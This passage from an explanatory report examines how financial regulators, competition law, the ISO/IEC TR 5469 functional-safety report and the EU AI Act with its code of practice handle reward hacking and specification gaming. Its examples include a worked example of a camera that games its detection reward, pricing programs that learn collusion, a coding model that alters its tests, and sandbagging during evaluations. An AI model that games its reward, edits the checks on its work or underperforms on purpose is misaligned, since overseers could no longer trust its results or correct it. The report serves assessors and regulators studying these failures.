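The Committee presented this as a possibility and cited no experiment or incident in the passage. Autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. The simulations support the worry about collusion much better than the worry that a model could provoke a crisis. In a footnote, the Committee explained that a model's goal is its objective function, but its example was a model that predicts prices, and it warned only about fitting past data too closely, not about an objective that leaves something out.

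The Bank of England's position moved in 2026. In March, its Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). In June, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, told a European Central Bank forum that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (*Agents of change*, 2026, as quoted by Seers in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). Seers called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

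Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *AI and collusion* (2026) in March. The law publisher Conventus Law reports that the CMA screens for algorithmic collusion and has set out steps it expects businesses to take. The CMA had announced on 2 March an investigation into three hotel chains suspected of sharing sensitive information through a third party. That case follows an older pattern in which people exchange information with the help of software. A Mondaq article describes a separate CMA analysis of "agentic collusion", in which competing firms' agents interact in ways that weaken competition.

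### What supervisors test

The Committee's 2025 paper tracks AI in financial markets through a survey of firms, intelligence from supervisors and traders, outside research, and market data such as volatility and positions. These sources could reveal unusual market behavior, but not necessarily which program caused it or what reward that program was optimizing. Firms are expected to manage the risks of their own models.

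Simulation could come closer to detecting a model that learns to provoke market stress, but Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on "herding", where many traders sell at once and deepen a fall. A model that provokes stress need not follow the herd. A simulation that imposes the shock from outside and records who sells will not identify a model that would have caused the shock itself.

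Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities subpoena pricing programs and test them in a replica of the industry, and Clark and Ershov propose doing so before any complaint arises. The forced price cut would be a good test because it shows how a program responds when a rival deviates, regardless of the program's profits. But an agency that paired the program with an unfamiliar rival might see only the low initial gain. In a noisy financial market, the equivalent test would find no retaliation, even if profits were well above the competitive level.

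The code of a Q-learning program specifies how the program learns, and the pricing rule is stored in thousands of learned values. Reading the code would therefore be less useful than Clark and Ershov imply when they say that it specifies the pricing rules directly. Calvano and colleagues could inspect every learned value and still found no representative strategy, because the strategies varied so much between sessions.

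The misconduct framing also omits gaming that harms only the firm. A firm might pick trading programs by their profit in a backtest, a replay of historical data. If the simulator fills any order at the last quoted price, however large the order, a program that exploits this can show high profits in the backtest and then lose the firm money in live trading. No rival or customer has paid too much, so a competition authority has no case. The Bank's concern with model risk and overfitting comes close to this problem, but the historical data may be sound. The flaw is in the simulator, so a validator who ran fresh data through it would pass the program again.

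The law covers harm to clients more clearly. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that under the CMA's 2026 guidance on consumer law, firms are accountable for what their AI agents do, even when someone else supplied the agents. But that guidance concerns consumer protection, and an investigator looking for coordination between rivals would have little reason to examine how one firm's agent treats that firm's customers.

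### Offences that need an agreement or an intention

Clark and Ershov say that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition statute in most jurisdictions, even if prices then rise. Authorities have concentrated on explicit communication, and programs like those in the simulations don't communicate explicitly. EU law has a broader concept, the "concerted practice", which requires a "meeting of minds" but no formal agreement. A lawyer interviewed in Financier Worldwide's *Algorithmic collusion* (2026) calls this a deliberately low threshold. It's still unclear how the "meeting of minds" requirement applies to two pricing programs that have adapted to each other.

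One reply is to look for carelessness instead of intent. In a note for the OECD, *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, Thiemann (2025) says that authorities may need to assess design choices, governance and oversight, and that firms could be responsible for negligent deployment or missing safeguards. The law firm Bristows says authorities are increasingly asking whether anticompetitive effects were foreseeable. After the 2020 simulations, a firm that rewards a program only for profit would have some difficulty arguing that such effects were unforeseeable.

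The German Monopolies Commission went further with an option that would require a firm to prove that its algorithm had not contributed to prohibited conduct that had occurred. The Commission also suggested extending liability to outside suppliers of IT expertise, which would matter if many petrol stations used the same product.

A stricter response is to hold the deploying firm responsible for whatever its algorithm does, as the consumer guidance does. This establishes who is responsible, but not whether the conduct was unlawful. Competition law generally allows a shopkeeper to watch a rival's prices and match them without communicating with the rival, so attributing a program's price matching to the shopkeeper doesn't make it unlawful. Strict responsibility would work better for manipulation, provided the law prohibited the trading pattern itself without also requiring proof of purpose.

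Some economists therefore want competition law to target the pricing rule itself, such as one that punishes rivals for cutting prices. Authorities would no longer need to find an agreement, but they would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since a shop that matches a rival's discount may just be trying to keep its customers.

The Bank also relies on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes individuals accountable for conduct and competence. But Breeden said in June 2026 that keeping a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. A manager could still answer for decisions made before deployment, including what the reward left out and whether anyone tested how the program would exploit the omission.

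## 2020 to 2024: quality and functional safety standards

Quality and safety engineers check a product against requirements, which are written statements of what the product has to do. Between 2020 and 2024, international committees extended this method to AI, and one of their documents included a separate clause on reward hacking.

That document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. ISO published it in January 2024 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment. Functional safety deals with safety functions, such as the emergency stop that brings a machine to a safe state when something dangerous happens. While the committee was still drafting the report, KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, wrote in *Artificial intelligence in the context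 of functional safety* that it would be the first to set out principles for developing and scrutinizing AI-based functions of this kind. The full text is openly available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### One paragraph on reward hacking

Clause 8.4.3.1 of TR 5469 is a single paragraph titled "Reward hacking algorithms". It defines these as "methods where AI technology finds a way to “game” its reward function" and so arrives at a mathematically better solution. The solution is dangerous if it violates assumptions and constraints of the real situation the system is meant for.

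This is close to the definition that Krakovna and colleagues gave in 2020. The condition about danger allows for surprising solutions that break no constraint, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. The word "assumptions" is also well chosen, because agents often exploit something that nobody thought to write down. The title is less apt, because it suggests that reward hacking belongs to a particular family of algorithms, when it can arise in almost any system trained on a reward. An engineer who has never heard of a "reward hacking algorithm" could reasonably conclude that the clause doesn't apply to their product.

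The clause's example is an AI system that detects people as its camera sweeps an area. The system learns to follow people with its sensors because detecting them constantly earns very high rewards, so it may miss critical events elsewhere.

The clause then gives two countermeasures. Developers can use an independent system that verifies the main system's reward claims, and that learns and adapts to counter it. Or they can train a separate reward function in advance, based solely on the desired outcome and with no direct relationship to the main system. Both closely resemble ideas on the list of ten in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), but the clause cites no source for them or for how well they work, and the report's long bibliography omits the paper.

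### The camera in numbers

TR 5469 gives no figures for its example, so the ones here are invented. Suppose one camera covers four areas of a factory but can view only one at a time. Two people work in the loading bay all day. One of the other three areas contains a metal press. Someone walks through each of these three areas about once every 150 seconds, at random times, and is there for 15 seconds. The camera earns one point per second for each person it detects.

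A camera that sweeps steadily spends 15 seconds of every minute on each area. It scores 2 × 15 = 30 points in the loading bay. The other three areas each have somebody in them a tenth of the time, so the camera scores 1.5 points in each, or 4.5 in total. A camera that stays on the loading bay scores 2 × 60 = 120 points.

The factory wants the camera to notice people who enter the other areas, which happens 72 times an hour. The sweeping camera catches at least a glimpse of anyone who arrives during its 15-second look or in the 15 seconds before, which is half the time.

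| Camera behaviour | Points per minute | Visits noticed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps all four areas | 34.5 | 36 of 72 |
| Stays on the loading bay | 120 | 0 of 72 |

The reward is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' test, because changing the policy more than triples the proxy return and reduces the true return to zero, even though every detection the second camera reports is correct.

Because of that last fact, the independent checker will approve all 120 points if it only confirms that there is a person wherever the camera reports one. It would catch a camera that reported coat stands as people, but that is a different kind of gaming. To stop the camera from lingering, the checker has to award points differently. If it gives one point for each new person and none for continuing to watch, sweeping earns 38 points an hour (the two workers and 36 visitors) and staying put earns 2.

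But the checker now has to recognize people it has already seen. If it treats everyone who comes back into view as new, a sweeping camera earns 156 points an hour, because it returns to the loading bay 60 times. A camera that turns away from the loading bay and back every two seconds earns 3,600. This is presumably why the clause adds that the checking system should learn and adapt.

The separate reward function avoids this contest if someone builds it well. Safety staff could label recordings by whether the camera had noticed each visitor, and developers could train the reward on those labels before the camera began learning. But it is hard to ensure that the reward is "based solely on the desired outcome". If the staff labelled the recordings by whether people were in view, the new reward would repeat the old mistake. The countermeasure works when someone can state the desired outcome correctly,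 but in that case the original reward could have been right too.

### Beside exploration, apart from attack

TR 5469 places the clause under "Issues related to environments", in a part about learning from the environment. The only other topic there is safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without doing harm in the process. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had also listed the two problems together, as kinds of accident.

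Subclause 8.5 of TR 5469 covers two kinds of malicious input. For inputs that break the software, such as those that cause a buffer overflow, it refers readers to existing information security standards. It spends about a page on inputs that make a model compute the wrong answer, such as stickers on an object, and includes countermeasures. TR 5469 advises developers to analyse possible attackers and victims before they decide how much protection to add, but that analysis would find no attacker in the case of the camera.

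An agent that overflows a buffer to raise its own reward is hard to classify under this arrangement, as it is under Microsoft's division of failures by intent. Subclause 8.5 covers inputs that someone has crafted on purpose, and clause 8.4.3.1 does not mention software vulnerabilities.

Because reward hacking is classed as a matter of learning from the environment, it also matters when the learning happens. TR 5469 offers an example scheme that grades each use of AI from A1, where the AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, to D, where it has no effect on a safety function. For every grade except D, the scheme allows learning only during development. This rules out a safety camera that keeps learning on the factory floor, but not one that learned in a simulator to follow people, because freezing the model afterward preserves that behavior. A checking system that has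 to adapt to the camera must also do so before the product ships.

The report mentions reward hacking again in a note to clause 9.1 on the word "validation". Machine learning engineers use the word for a check that training has converged, meaning that further training no longer improves the result, while safety engineers use it much more broadly. The note warns that convergence does not guarantee the quality of the product and gives reward hacking as its example. An assessor could cite the note when a developer presents a smooth training curve as evidence of safety, since the curve shows only that the system became good at earning its reward.

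### What the tests would find

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) introduced the draft report by defining basic terms of functional safety. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to perform a required function. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. A failure occurs when a unit stops providing a required function or operates other than as required.

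The camera that stays on the loading bay has no fault in this sense, because nothing about it is abnormal. It makes no error, because the people it reports are there. Whether it has failed depends on how the requirement is worded. The camera works if it only has to detect people, but if it has to notice anyone who enters any of the four areas, it fails 72 times an hour. Under the second requirement, which is the better one, this would count as what TR 5469 calls a systematic failure. Such a failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design or something similar can remove, so replacing the camera with an identical one would not help.

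A quality assessor would normally begin by checking whether the product conforms to its specification. A learned system may have little specification to check against. TR 5469 acknowledges that the choice of training data and the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) take the place of a formal specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. Where the reward serves as the specification, the camera that earns 120 points conforms to it better than the one that earns 34.5.

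The assessor next tests accuracy by showing the detector several thousand labelled photographs from all four areas, and it finds the people in nearly all of them. The result is genuine, but the choice of photographs had already determined where the detector would look. TR 5469 says that accuracy is generally not enough for functional safety and that single metrics can obscure safety issues because they reduce information.

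In a robustness test, the assessor dims the lights or adds noise to the image. A robust camera keeps detecting and tracking the loading-bay workers under these conditions, so robustness makes the unwanted behaviour more reliable.

Hazard analysis has a much better chance of catching the problem. Safety engineers list the ways people could get hurt, and an obvious one is that somebody walks up to the press unseen. According to TR 5469, test data should cover every relevant scenario on the list, with all reasonable variations, in sufficient quantity and diversity, and the results should be stable under expected changes in the input. The camera could still pass if the data consist of photographs taken beside the press, but it would fail a test of the whole system, which TR 5469 recommends as a complement. If a colleague walks past the press 20 times while two others work in the loading bay,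 the sweeping camera will detect about ten of the walks and the other camera none.

Such a test has the strength of not needing a theory of reward hacking, but its result can depend on whether people are in the loading bay. If the test team clears the bay first, perhaps for safety, the camera has nobody to follow and may start to look around. The team would then record a reasonable result in conditions that never occur during a working day.

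Clause 9, on verification and validation, and clause 10, on control and mitigation, contain no test designed to reveal gaming. Clause 9.2.5 refers back to the part that includes reward hacking, but describes its contents as "drifts", which are changes over time that are usually fixed by retraining or updating the model. Retraining would not fix the camera if the reward stayed the same, because it would learn to watch the loading bay again.

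Clause 9.3.6 comes closer to addressing specification gaming. It notes that engineers find it hard to build a reliable test oracle, the source of information used to determine whether a test has passed, for some systems, including those trained by reinforcement learning. It suggests comparing the system with a well-tested alternative, or changing the design so that no safety risk depends on the learned part. A comparison with an ordinary sweeping camera would reveal the difference immediately if someone checked where the two cameras pointed as well as how many people they found.

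*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measuring a system's whole course of action as evidence for this kind of analysis. Its examples are the rate of unsafe actions, whether the system asks for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. This is the right approach, since the time the camera spends on each area would reveal the problem within minutes. The rate of unsafe actions would not reveal it, because no single movement of the camera is unsafe.

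### Containing a system that games its reward

Functional safety relies on system design as well as testing. Egawa and Mariani describe three ways to build a safe system around a learned component: a simpler back-up can take over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions, a supervisor can keep the component within limits, or several learned components can run in parallel, with the output decided by vote.

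The monitors that TR 5469 describes for the back-up arrangement check for unfamiliar inputs, outputs beyond a known boundary, or low confidence. The loading-bay workers are the camera's most familiar input, and it detects them with high confidence, so a monitor would need a boundary based on the camera's purpose, such as a maximum time without viewing the press.

A supervisor could enforce the same limit by moving the camera on after 15 seconds, which would bring back the steady sweep and the 36 visits an hour. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can inhibit a learned component until it merely mimics the limiter, and the learning camera would do much the same here by just rotating. That may be a good outcome for safety, but even the steady sweep misses half the visits, so the press needs a guard that does not depend on the camera.

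Gaming defeats voting more easily than it defeats the other arrangements. If three cameras are trained on the same reward, all three will watch the loading bay and the voter will detect no disagreement. TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, and its list of ways to achieve diversity includes different teams, different training data and "different problem formulations". The last of these would help against gaming. If one camera were rewarded for detecting people and another for visiting every area, they would soon disagree, which would show an engineer that at least one of the rewards was wrong. The report recommends diversity as a protection against systematic failures in general and does not connect it with reward hacking.

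Unlike better rewards, all of these arrangements can work even if nobody ever discovers what the camera has learned. A light curtain stops the press when an arm crosses it, wherever the camera is pointing. This is probably the best protection against a known physical hazard that any document from this period describes.

### The safety engineer's reply

A safety engineer could object that the argument so far is unfair. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, so it can't find a fault in the specification itself. For this reason, engineers use a separate activity, validation, to check whether the product meets the real need.

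The standards partly support the objection. TR 5469 takes its life cycle from IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard, and that life cycle has a separate phase for overall safety validation. TR 5469's table of techniques lists tracing safety requirements back to "the perceived safety needs" as applicable to AI as well as to other software. For the camera, an engineer would trace the requirement to detect people back to the danger that someone might approach the press unseen, and would see that detecting the same two people all day does not address that danger. According to the table on software testing, a test set should aim to cover the desired task while also considering unintended behaviour.

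*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers hardware and systematic faults in road vehicles, while ISO 21448 also covers cases where every part works and the vehicle is still dangerous. Causes include a performance limit, such as a weak sensor, and an insufficient specification that leads to hazardous behaviour under some triggering condition. The camera fits the second description well, because its specification leaves out three areas of the factory and the triggering condition is that people are working in the fourth. An assessor who looked for triggering conditions would know not to clear the loading bay before the test.

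When the specification is at fault, gaming escapes verification. Validation can still catch it, but only if validators can learn the real need from a source other than the reward. In a factory they usually can, because the hazard is visible, accident records exist, and the press can injure people regardless of how the camera's designers defined success.

The reply is weaker where the damage is not physical. TR 5469 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The CoastRunners boat caused no harm in that sense, because it damaged only objects in a video game. A hiring program that reaches its accuracy figure by a shortcut causes none either, so its hazard analysis would have no entry for a validator to start from.

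Simulation is another difficulty. TR 5469 describes simulation as valuable because it can provide accurate ground truth and cover situations that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. The report also says that engineers should verify and validate the simulator itself, including checking that it behaves realistically for inputs outside the validation tests. That advice applies to the simulated robot that slid along with its legs hooked together. But a team can check only a sample of a simulator's behaviour, while a learning system may make millions of attempts in it and is rewarded for exploiting any flaw that helps. Physical tests, which the report recommends for uncovering unknown hazards, are the better safeguard here because the robot could not slide that way on a real floor.

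Validation methods for AI were also unfinished. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of standards, listed an ISO/IEC specification on the verification and validation analysis of AI systems as still under development. TR 5469 illustrates the difficulty of defining every possible case with the example of a system that has to detect every pedestrian on the road, including a person in a wheelchair. Engineers who struggle to specify a need that everybody understands will find it even harder to notice when a reward omits part of it.

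### Neighbouring standards on trust, quality and risk

TR 5469 is one of several related documents, and an assessor may well use a different one, which would affect what they call the camera's behaviour. The same survey lists ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020, an overview of trustworthiness in AI, and ISO/IEC 25059:2023, a quality model for AI systems, which is a structured set of qualities for engineers to evaluate.

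Under the heading of trustworthiness, the natural question is whether anyone can explain what the system does. TR 5469 refers readers to TR 24028 on explainability and describes heat maps that show which parts of a network contributed to a decision. A heat map of a detection would highlight a worker in the loading bay, which would explain why the camera reported a person but not why it was pointing there. The assessor has to ask for an explanation of the camera's movements as well as its detections.

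For a quality assessor, the closest idea is probably functional completeness, which TR 5469 takes from ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software. The camera is functionally incomplete because it doesn't do part of its job. TR 5469 says that developers can pursue completeness through an extremely detailed specification, training data that cover the whole environment, or both. A requirement to visit all four areas would fix this camera. But even a detailed specification that looks complete to its developers may still have a gap that the system exploits.

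Risk management standards offer a more promising definition. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, builds on ISO 31000, a standard for all kinds of risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and a note adds that an effect is a deviation from the expected, which can be positive, negative or both. An unexpectedly high score would therefore be something to investigate. TR 5469 quotes this definition but uses the narrower one from functional safety, the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under that definition, an unexpectedly high score is a risk only if someone has already linked it to harm.

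An auditor using the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 would examine the company rather than the camera. The auditor could ask who approved the reward, whether anyone reviewed it, and what the company does when a result looks too good.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*, the framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its characteristics of trustworthy AI include validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness.

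Gaming could come under several of the trustworthiness characteristics in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Validity is the best fit, because the score given to the camera guarding the press is not a valid measure of how well it protects anyone. Safety also applies once somebody is near the press. An assessor who chose security would start looking for an intruder. If the assessor treats the reward as part of the system's purpose and context, the team considers gaming while it is mapping risks and can still change the design. Treating the reward as a question of metrics delays this until measurement, after the camera has been trained. An assessor faces the same choices when using the Generative AI Profile, the companion that NIST published in 2024 for systems that produce text, images and other content.

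### An informative report and its successor

TR 5469 is a technical report, so an assessor cannot fail a product for not following it. The wording of clause 8.4.3.1 reflects this. It says that reward hacking "is countered by" an independent checking system, as though describing common practice, and does not require developers to use one.

A developer could also follow TR 5469 quite closely without reaching its paragraph on reward hacking. Under the report's approach, developers select the relevant properties case by case, and its two worked examples are a self-driving car's camera system and a warehouse robot. The properties chosen for them include specifiability, robustness and domain shift (a change between the training conditions and the conditions of use), but not reward hacking. The omission is understandable, because both examples use networks that interpret images, and such networks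 often learn from labelled data without any reward. However, it leaves the report with no example of how to turn the paragraph on reward hacking into an acceptance criterion.

IEC 61508 ranks three steps for reducing risk: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 deals with guards and protective devices and offers no method for AI used in the other two steps. It therefore leaves out one of the most effective ways to reduce risk, inherently safe design, which would seem to include choosing a better reward for a machine's main controller.

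The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, listed all three as in progress in May 2026. The IEC's functional safety experts are developing them with the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies can still ask for changes at the committee draft stage.

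According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the published scope of Part 1 covers requirements on "properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques, and architectures". TR 5469 treats reward hacking as a risk factor, so Part 1 could cover it but might not. BSI, the British standards body, has published the proposal for Part 3, which mentions unpredictable behaviour in complex scenarios and the difficulty of validating AI decisions, but not reward hacking.

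TR 5469 covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions, and its successor, TS 22440, adds the use of AI to verify them. A verifying system also works toward some measure of success, perhaps the number of defects it reports or tests it completes. If developers train it on that measure, TS 22440 will need to address the problem of the camera again, this time for a system whose output other engineers treat as evidence.

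## 2021 to 2025: the EU AI Act and its code for the most advanced models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act turned several ideas from quality and safety engineering into legal requirements, including risk management, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems. It classifies the most advanced general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and a voluntary code supplies the detail. Neither the Act's articles on risk management and accuracy nor the code's chapter on safety uses the terms "specification gaming" or "reward hacking", so an assessor has to look for other wording that covers the behaviour.

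### What the high-risk rules could reach

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants trained it to predict whom recruiters had invited to interview, and the software achieved its accuracy by recognizing the CV template of one successful recruitment agency.

Article 9 of the Act requires the company to manage risks throughout the system's life. It has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when customers use the system for its intended purpose. Gaming can fall under this requirement because it happens even when nobody misuses the product. However, the shortcut counts only if it threatens one of those interests. If the template is rare among older or foreign applicants, the program may be discriminating against them. But when the program just selects weaker staff, the employer loses money and Article 9 offers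 little protection.

The same article requires tests against metrics that the company has defined in advance and that are "appropriate to the intended purpose". An assessor could use this wording to challenge the proxy, because predicting recruiters' past choices is not the same as finding suitable staff. Annex IV, which lists the required technical documentation, is even more useful because the company must state "what the system is designed to optimise for". This is close to what the cleaners needed to know about the office robot's reward. The original Act already let small and medium-sized companies simplify this documentation. The amendments of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces, extended the option to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. How much all these companies reveal about the objective will depend partly on the form that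 the Commission designs.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gaming largely falls outside all three. The company must declare the program's accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but a figure inflated by the template would only make the program look better to buyers. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the program may use its shortcut when none of these is present. The cybersecurity paragraph concerns "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to exploit the system's vulnerabilities, and no third party is involved.

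One sentence of Article 15 does address a known cause of gaming. If a system keeps learning after its release, its developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, which the Act calls "feedback loops". The 2021 proposal already contained a version of this rule. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a similar loop, in which adverts gain clicks because the software shows them in larger type. The rule would apply to the hiring program if it kept learning from interviews that it had itself recommended, but not if it learned the template before release and then stopped learning. Feedback loops are also only one of the six causes of gaming that the paper lists.

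The Act lets providers of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the people who chose the accuracy metric may also decide whether it was appropriate.

### Late standards and later dates

CEN-CENELEC planned separate harmonised standards on risk management and on accuracy and robustness, but published its quality management standard first. That standard doesn't include a common test for accuracy, robustness or specification gaming, so companies still have to choose and justify their own metrics.

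The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at 16 months for those uses and 12 months for products covered by Annex I.

| Obligations | Original date | Date now in force |
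|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments left Articles 9 and 15 unchanged but reduced their reach in some cases. The Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 to certain products if other EU product law gives equivalent protection. Systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This cybersecurity rule is reasonable for attacks by outsiders, but it gives an assessor even less reason to look for an exploit the system found by itself.

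Another amendment could help because it requires the original provider of an AI system to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" to any company that turns the system into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change. A known tendency to game tests would seem to be a failure mode, but a provider that never looked for it would have nothing to disclose.

### A code for a handful of developers

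Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the current threshold as more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the code say they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers.

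The Act requires these developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025 by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The chapter, including its glossary and appendices, does not contain the terms "reward hacking", "specification gaming" or "cheating".

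But Measure 7.1 of the chapter requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to operate. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything. This gives an assessor of gaming a much-needed written statement of intent, separate from the score, to compare with the model's behaviour.

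### Propensities that could cover gaming

Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten model "propensities", or behavioral tendencies. Four of them could cover at least some specification gaming.

| Propensity | Gaming it could cover | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | Almost any case, since gaming is behaviour that the designers did not intend | A single exploit may not establish a tendency |
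| Lack of performance reliability | Code that passes its tests and then fails in use | A model that earns its score by the same trick every time |
| Lawlessness | An agent that breaks into a server to find the answers to a test | An agent that edits a test file it has permission to edit |
| "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | An agent that keeps pursuing a score after somebody tells it to stop | The CoastRunners boat, which resisted nobody |

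Misalignment with human intent is clearly the best match for specification gaming. Lawlessness includes acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to people's legally protected interests, so it might also cover a pricing program that learned to keep prices high. Somebody would first have to decide whether customers have a legally protected interest in competition between programs that never made an agreement.

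A propensity on this list is a possible source of systemic risk rather than a systemic risk itself, and signatories take it into account when they identify risks. This distinction affects how they decide whether a model is acceptable, because Measure 4.1 requires them to define risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities but only allows them to add its propensities. A model that began to game its tests twice as often could therefore stay in the same tier if it had become no more capable.

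Other measures give signatories some reason to notice the increase. Signatories must include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours", and the code gives a material change in propensities as one example of a reason to update their report to the AI Office. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) argues that general capability scores often fail to measure specific harmful behaviours, and recommends combining them with safety tests that look for those behaviours directly.

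### What counts as loss of control

Signatories must assess four specified systemic risks, in addition to any others they identify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Specification gaming most plausibly belongs under loss of control. Appendix 1.4 defines this as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and lists misalignment with human intent as one possible source.

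Read literally, the word "reliably" makes this definition broad. Suppose a developer tells a coding model not to alter the tests that check its work, and the model alters them in one run out of ten. The developer can still retrain the model or shut it down, but can't reliably direct it.

Samwald and colleagues would probably not want every such case treated as loss of control. Signatories must interpret the appendix in good faith, based on the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires effects that can spread at scale. Altering tests in somebody's weekend project would not easily meet that requirement. The case for loss of control would be much stronger if a model with the same habit helped to train or evaluate its successors. The definition of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve AI, and Measure 7.1 requires signatories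 to describe any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, also treats loss of control as a serious concern. It describes a more dramatic scenario, in which a future system makes an unexpected leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. An assessor with that scenario in mind would look for self-replication and attempts to gain power, and would have little reason to check for an altered test. The EU definition includes self-replication and power-seeking too, but its reference to human intent means it could also cover ordinary specification gaming. Neither document explicitly connects loss of control to specification gaming. The Chinese framework is guidance,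 so an assessor could not enforce it.

### How the wording changed

The final wording developed over three drafts. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, described loss of control simply as an inability to control powerful autonomous models. Its list of "dangerous model propensities" already included misalignment with human intent, goal-pursuing and "lack of reliability and security".

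That draft also classified risks by their nature, in a way that would have helped with specification gaming. A risk could be unintentional, "including misalignment", and could combine high probability with low impact. Both descriptions fit a model that often takes small shortcuts. The final chapter has no category for frequent, minor harm. It instead lists contributing characteristics, such as whether a risk materializes quickly, triggers chain reactions or is hard to reverse.

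The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and listed evading oversight and a tendency to "deceive" as examples. It added lawlessness to the propensities. It also introduced most of the testing rules that matter for gaming, including internal validity, inspecting trajectories (the step-by-step records of what a model did), and a warning about models that deliberately underperform.

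By the final version, the risk was again called "loss of control", and its definition referred to people's ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. "Lack of reliability and security" had become "lack of performance reliability", which fits specification gaming slightly better because it no longer mixes the model's own conduct with its defences. The final text added "harmful" before "resistance to goal modification", which narrows that entry.

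The drafters understood the problem of bad proxies, at least where their own rules were concerned. The first draft called for measures and performance indicators that were "robust to circumvention or misspecification" and advised against unnecessary proxy metrics. Yet the second draft proposed many numerical indicators. One set a target for the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's abilities for its most serious risks, at 75 per cent of the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety. A company could have met this target by assigning enough people for long enough, even if they learned nothing.

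The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped the indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. It kept the warning about misspecification, but the warning covered only companies satisfying the letter of the code, not models satisfying the letter of a test.

### Scores that are too low

Appendix 3 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test their models during a full risk assessment. Elicitation means technical work to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or further training. It must minimize the risk of under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out an ability, and the risk that the model deceives them during the test. The appendix gives sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as an example of such deception.

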